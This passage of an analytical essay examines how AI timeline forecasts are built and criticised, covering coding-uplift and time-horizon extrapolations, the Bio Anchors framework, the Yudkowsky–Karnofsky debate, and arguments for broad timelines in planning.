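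Kwa had argued that even guesses about uplift are evidence against the latest dates. If AI made coders 1.6 times as productive at the start of 2026, it was doing about 37.5 percent of the work, and if it was doing at most 20 percent a year earlier, automation was rising steeply. He had taken the 1.6 from the AI Futures Model's website, but the model's author then said the figure should have been 1.8. In Kwa's formula, that small correction raises the share to 44 percent and shortens the time to 95 percent automation, at a constant pace, from 3.9 to 2.7 years. Uplift constrains the pace of automation, but the guesses available in February 2026 were too rough to constrain it tightly. The two agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better measure by the end of the year.

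### The 2026 updates

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. They did so partly in response to new data from METR's updated time-horizon measurements, though the update also lists other reasons.

The August 2026 update changed how the model sets the compute requirement. AI Futures Project now combines three anchors: time horizon, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue. It gives uplift the most weight. The group had come to see large weaknesses in time horizon, including disagreement about its curvature and doubt about whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

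A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate:

wait = doubling time × log2[(uplift of an automated coder − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a twofold uplift today, a doubling time of five months and a 20-fold uplift for an automated coder. These give a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. The date now responds clearly to the data. The next table shows this by changing only today's uplift.

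| Uplift today | Where the figure comes from | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 months |
| 1.7 | A private estimate for all AI research labour | 24 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 13 months |

By comparison, raising the threshold from 20-fold to 32-fold, the full model's median-case figure, adds less than four months. By this section's test, that is a real improvement over the accelerating curve.

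The observations conflict. METR thought its study understated uplift, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo thinks Anthropic's staff probably overstate it. Their answers over seven months imply that (uplift − 1) doubled about every two months. The authors lengthen this to 3.5 months because the latest model was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthens it again to five, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the pace was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, his wait would be 15 months instead of 21. The disagreement is at least about quantities that someone could measure now.

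The revenue anchor is based on a curve relating the leading company's annualised revenue to AI capability, and on a guess at the revenue that would correspond to an automated coder. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute companies devote to serving customers, so its link to coding ability is looser.

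All three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. He had chosen the parameters for each anchor before seeing the results, but he chose them all himself and already had a view of the date. The authors acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had looked at the simplified model's output before setting his uplift parameters. Agreement among the anchors would be stronger evidence if a different person had estimated each one without knowing the other estimates.

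The August forecasts give slightly earlier dates than the previous ones. They are now conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would not count against them.

### Can time-horizon data fix the curvature?

METR's data do show growth speeding up. The time horizon doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025 and about every four from 2024. An accelerating curve would produce this pattern, but so would a single jump from one constant growth rate to a faster one. In the December 2025 post, Kokotajlo leans towards attributing the speedup to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Companies began scaling it up in 2024, and they can't keep expanding it at the same pace once it takes up most of their training compute. Other benchmarks sped up at the same time, though no one expects their scores to reach infinity. He still considers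 the accelerating curve plausible.

Future measurements could distinguish between these explanations, but only slowly. Suppose two curves have the same current horizon of 12 hours and the same next doubling time of four months. On one curve, every later doubling also takes four months, while on the other, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

| Time from now | Constant speed | 10% shortening |
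|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96 hours | 125 hours |
| 2 years | 770 hours | 5,000 hours |

After a year, the two values differ by 30 percent. METR's confidence intervals in March 2026 often extended a factor of two in both directions, so that difference would be too small to detect. The suite had only about 230 tasks, and none took people more than 30 hours, so METR could not test either value directly. The gap would be obvious by the second year, but confirming it would take tasks that occupy a skilled person for months.

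When a system's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the estimate also depends on the choice of analysis. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50 percent horizon at the time, METR reports about 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers this to about seven. METR also ran a changed-data test, altering the results so that the system succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the system's record, the estimated 50 percent horizon fell to nine hours, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled. This happened because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Since the 50 percent horizon can fall when performance improves, it is a poor basis for estimating a slight bend in the trend.

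Current time-horizon data therefore can't determine the curvature. They constrain the recent doubling time, which matters a great deal to the forecast, but they are compatible with curves that give very different dates. The parameter d is non-identifiable, just as the compute requirement was. Longer tasks would help, but they cost more because METR has to build them and pay people to complete them. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, just when the curves were due to diverge.

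More data may not narrow the forecast. An author at AI Futures Project said that another year of evidence should, on average, reduce the uncertainty about the automated coder, but could easily increase it. If progress looks slower, the remaining probability spreads over more years, partly because compute and staff grow more slowly in the later years of the projection.

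## How do modelers answer the charge that they restate their assumptions?

Few modelers deny that judgement drives much of their forecasts. They give several arguments that a forecast can be useful anyway.

### Bounds instead of a date

Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms of Bio Anchors. In his Cold Takes essay, he wrote that the framework "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, and as if compute were the only major obstacle. He expected both assumptions to prove wrong. He noted that climate models try to include every major factor that affects temperature, whereas Bio Anchors leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. He therefore thought it could show which probabilities would be hard to defend, but couldn't pinpoint the most likely year.

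| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 40–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two-thirds | one-third to 80–90% |

Karnofsky's later bounds rely on the upper anchors. On Cotra's growth assumptions, developers in 2060 could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and by 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. He added that 40 or 80 years is a long time in which to solve problems with data and algorithms.

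We can use the earlier reconstruction of Bio Anchors to test whether these bounds depend less on the prior than the median date does. The table shows the results of giving all 90 percent of the anchors' weight to one anchor at a time while keeping the 10 percent reserve. The calculation also caps algorithmic gains at five orders of magnitude, because that cap reproduces the report's probability of about 50 percent by 2100 for the evolution anchor alone.

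| Anchor with all the weight | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 77% | 90% | 90% |
| Medium horizon | 12% | 77% | 89% |
| Long horizon | 1% | 41% | 78% |
| Evolution | less than 0.1% | 12% | 48% |

Karnofsky's lower limit for 2100 holds even for a reader who accepts only the evolution anchor, which gives a probability of more than one-third. But someone who accepts only the long-horizon anchor gets 1 percent for 2036, well below his 10 percent minimum. He acknowledged this problem when he wrote that if long-horizon tasks turn out to be important, it's hard to imagine enough compute by then.

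The figure for 2100 still depends on how much probability is reserved for requirements above every anchor. With Cotra's weights, the reconstruction gives 83 percent by 2100. Raising the reserve from 10 to 50 percent cuts that to 46 percent, and raising it to almost two-thirds cuts it to Karnofsky's lower limit. Neither the anchors nor past training runs show how large the reserve should be. The bound for 2100 is less sensitive than the median to changes in the anchors' weights, but just as sensitive to the possibility that all the anchors are too low.

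Karnofsky also used judgement to turn the bounds into probabilities. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which on most topics would mean a 60–65 percent chance. He lowered this to 50 percent because he thought the burden of proof lay with people who predict such a large change.

### Does the brain say anything about the date?

A bound on the compute a method requires assumes that the method would work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thought that assumption was probably false. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as an imagined dialogue, he suspected that a GPT-3 scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Language models have since gone well past GPT-4, but developers also added large amounts of reinforcement learning,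 so their progress isn't a clean test of his prediction.

Yudkowsky's main argument applies to any biological estimate. When AGI arrives depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know, and how much compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available compute, but Yudkowsky thought they knew almost nothing about how much AGI requires. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match this by about 2010 and that human-level AI would follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

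Yudkowsky compared computation with electrical power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy differently. He thought they used computation just as differently. He argued that putting wide intervals around several biological estimates would not help, because "doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you".

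In Bayesian terms, he was claiming that the brain estimate, like the fact that advanced AI hasn't arrived yet, gives no evidence for a requirement of 10^30 FLOP over one of 10^40. If he was right, a wide distribution centred on the brain estimate is a prior with an arbitrary centre.

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) lists what would make him take a forecast based on power use seriously. AI would have to improve systematically as it used more power, approach the brain's power use just as it began to succeed at tasks such as vision, and have reached insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power use. He thought computation already had similar properties. He also thought people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so evolution's total computation was relevant even if it was a poor median estimate.

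The reply is a good answer to the comparison with watts. AI systems improve with more computation, so the amount must matter. But this shows only that more compute brings AI closer to being transformative, not how much is enough. The comparison with insects could help estimate that amount, but deciding when a program is as capable as an insect takes judgement. Karnofsky gives the brain estimate some evidential weight, though not enough to place the centre of the distribution with any confidence.

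Yudkowsky had a better case against one of the growth inputs, Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress. He estimated that this rate made algorithms about 50 times more efficient in 2021 than in 2006. If so, researchers should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 using methods from before deep learning and 50 times as much compute, which he found absurd. The 2025 rerun showed that later estimates of algorithmic progress were much faster than Cotra's.

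Yudkowsky also changed his mind on one point while writing the dialogue. His imagined Open Philanthropy spokesman objects that he can't call the biological estimate both uninformative and predictably too high. Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice" in this. He now argues separately that the estimate provides very little evidence about the date, and that he thinks for other reasons that AGI will come sooner.

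### A tool for locating disagreements

Karnofsky describes Bio Anchors as a tool for informing a view about timelines, and the report's stated purpose supports this description. Cotra wrote that her model estimates the probability that some project could afford enough compute to train a transformative system with the machine-learning methods of the time, rather than directly estimating the probability of transformative AI. She expected it to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, when data or testing might hold developers back, and to underestimate the chance in the long term, when they might have found another way to build it. She still treated the results as a rough central estimate, so readers had some reason to take the median as a forecast.

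Such a tool should let people who disagree identify which input they disagree about, and Bio Anchors has done this. When Kokotajlo and Hadshar discussed the superforecasters' inputs, they traced much of their disagreement to the compute requirement.

Cotra's spreadsheet helps only with disagreements that its inputs can express. In the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, one reader argued that suitable training data and environments might be a bigger obstacle than compute. Another replied that anyone who thought so could raise the probability of that obstacle in the spreadsheet, to 25 percent for example. The first reader wanted an analysis of the data that developers would need and whether they knew how to produce it. Raising a catch-all probability records a worry about data without giving anyone else a reason to share it.

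People who use the tool can still reach very different dates. Karnofsky's own median was 40 years away, but he knew several people who had read the same analysis and arrived at 15 years or less. He mentioned them to answer Yudkowsky's complaint that AI forecasts always land about thirty years ahead. Their forecasts do answer that complaint, but they also show how much the date depends on the reader. Karnofsky added that people who expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology have no reason to change their minds because of the report.

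One commenter called the report "the opposite of compression", because it takes in many assumptions and produces a weaker conclusion. But another commenter, apparently Karnofsky, wrote that the report had lengthened his own timelines. It did so by showing him that some biological arguments for an early date were weaker than he had thought, not by supplying new data.

### Working out what the premises imply

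More generally, people can learn something from a model even if it contains only assumptions they already held, because they don't see everything that follows from their beliefs.

In the reconstruction of Bio Anchors, effective compute grows by thirteen orders of magnitude in about fifty years, from the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP in the late 2020s to the evolution anchor's median of 10^41 in the late 2070s. No single anchor implies this, and neither does the price of chips. Someone who accepts the growth rates and thinks the requirement lies in that range, but feels that transformative AI is centuries away, has to give up one of these beliefs or name an obstacle other than compute. This conclusion was new to the people Karnofsky was mainly addressing, who felt that AI was "nowhere close to happening".

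Davidson's challenge to sceptics about AGI by 2036 works in the same way.

In other models, the conclusion follows plainly from a single assumption. If probability is spread evenly over orders of magnitude of compute, the growth rate determines the yearly chance of arrival, as Christiano's reply implied. The accelerating curve in AI 2027 limits the wait no matter how many doublings remain. A computer simulation may make this harder to see, but the results still follow from the assumptions.

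A useful check is to ask someone who knows the inputs to guess the output before the model is run. If she guesses correctly, she has learned little from it. If the output surprises her, she should find out which combination of inputs produced it, since the cause may instead be a bug.

Even a surprising deduction supports its conclusion only as well as its premises are supported. If a conclusion follows from five independent premises that are each 80 percent likely, the argument shows only that the conclusion is at least 33 percent likely, though other arguments may raise that probability. This defence shows that modeling can be worthwhile without new evidence, but it gives no reason to believe the inputs.

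### Should a weak model guide decisions?

Yudkowsky's imagined spokesman also asks where a probability distribution should come from, if not from a model like Cotra's. Yudkowsky admits that he has an implicit distribution. He refuses to name a median year because he fears that a stated number would be worse than his intuition, but he acknowledges that he acts as if the median falls well before 2050. He advises discarding the model and adopting plans that work with no more than two years' warning. That advice also relies on a judgement about timing, which outsiders can't examine as easily as Cotra's spreadsheet.

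Lifland, an AI 2027 author, defended its timelines model in a similar way. He called it the "least bad" one available and said that publishing it made the team's reasoning transparent and let others correct it. titotal did correct it, and the team paid him a $500 reward.

The best available model may still not be good enough to use. titotal argued that modelers have to justify a model's complications or risk "smuggling in the answer you want". By his count, even the simpler AI 2027 method had nine parameters for eleven data points, and it left out regulation, total investment and the supply of data. He objected most to people basing life decisions on such models. He recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and warned against actions that would backfire badly if the forecast proved wrong.

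A bad model can be worse than no model. One of titotal's supporters cited the economist Paul Samuelson, who predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Anyone who planned around that forecast would have done better to admit they didn't know.

Defenders of AI 2027 replied that there may be no plan that works on every timeline. A person who wants to influence AI policy might join a government office immediately if AGI is three years away, but spend a decade building expertise if it is thirty years away. Staying in their current job also relies on a guess about when AGI will arrive. Judging whether a plan is robust requires at least a rough idea of which dates are likely.

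How much a model's weakness matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $50 million if transformative AI arrives within five years. It is worth buying if the chance exceeds 2 percent. The defensible priors in the invented forecast gave chances of 4 to 52 percent, so the precaution is worth buying under all of them. If it prevents a loss of only $5 million, the chance has to exceed 20 percent, and whether to buy it depends on the prior.

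So titotal is right about decisions of the second kind, which include many career choices. A published model makes it easier to see that the answer depends on an assumption, but it can't justify the assumption. For decisions of the first kind, a weak model or a rough guess is good enough.

### Accepting a wide forecast

The philosopher Toby Ord accepted in 2026 that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world. He argued that most people should therefore hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them have wide distributions themselves. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, had an 80 percent range from 2027 to after 2050 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's own range for transformative AI ran from 3 to 100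 years, with a median of 2038.

Ord was mainly interested in planning. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so writing one kept about 80 percent of the value it would have had without that risk. He wanted governments to hedge more against early arrival, and people already working on AI risk to consider projects that would be useful only if transformative AI comes late.

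Ord concedes most of the charge, since he doesn't claim that evidence determines the date. He does answer the complaint that forecasters are overconfident. But expert disagreement is an imperfect guide to how wide a forecast should be, because experts borrow from one another. Several of the main models use a compute requirement taken from Cotra, so their agreement could make the range look narrower than the evidence justifies.

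A wide forecast also contains assumptions about where the probability lies within the range. Yudkowsky gave the extreme example of a very wide forecast with a median of 50,000 years. Hardly anyone would call that forecast humble, because it implies about 99 percent confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years.

The same problem arises with a range like Ord's. Suppose two forecasters each put 10 percent on arrival within 3 years and 10 percent on arrival after 100 years. One spreads the other 80 percent evenly over the years in between, while the other spreads it evenly over the logarithm of the wait, so a wait of 5 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 20.

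| | Even by year | Even by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 5 years | 12% | 22% |
| Chance within 30 years | 32% | 63% |
| Median wait | 52 years | 17 years |

Either forecaster could decide to write the book, which would keep 88 percent of its value under one forecast and 78 percent under the other. But if a project took thirty years to produce benefits, only one of them would think it likely to finish in time.
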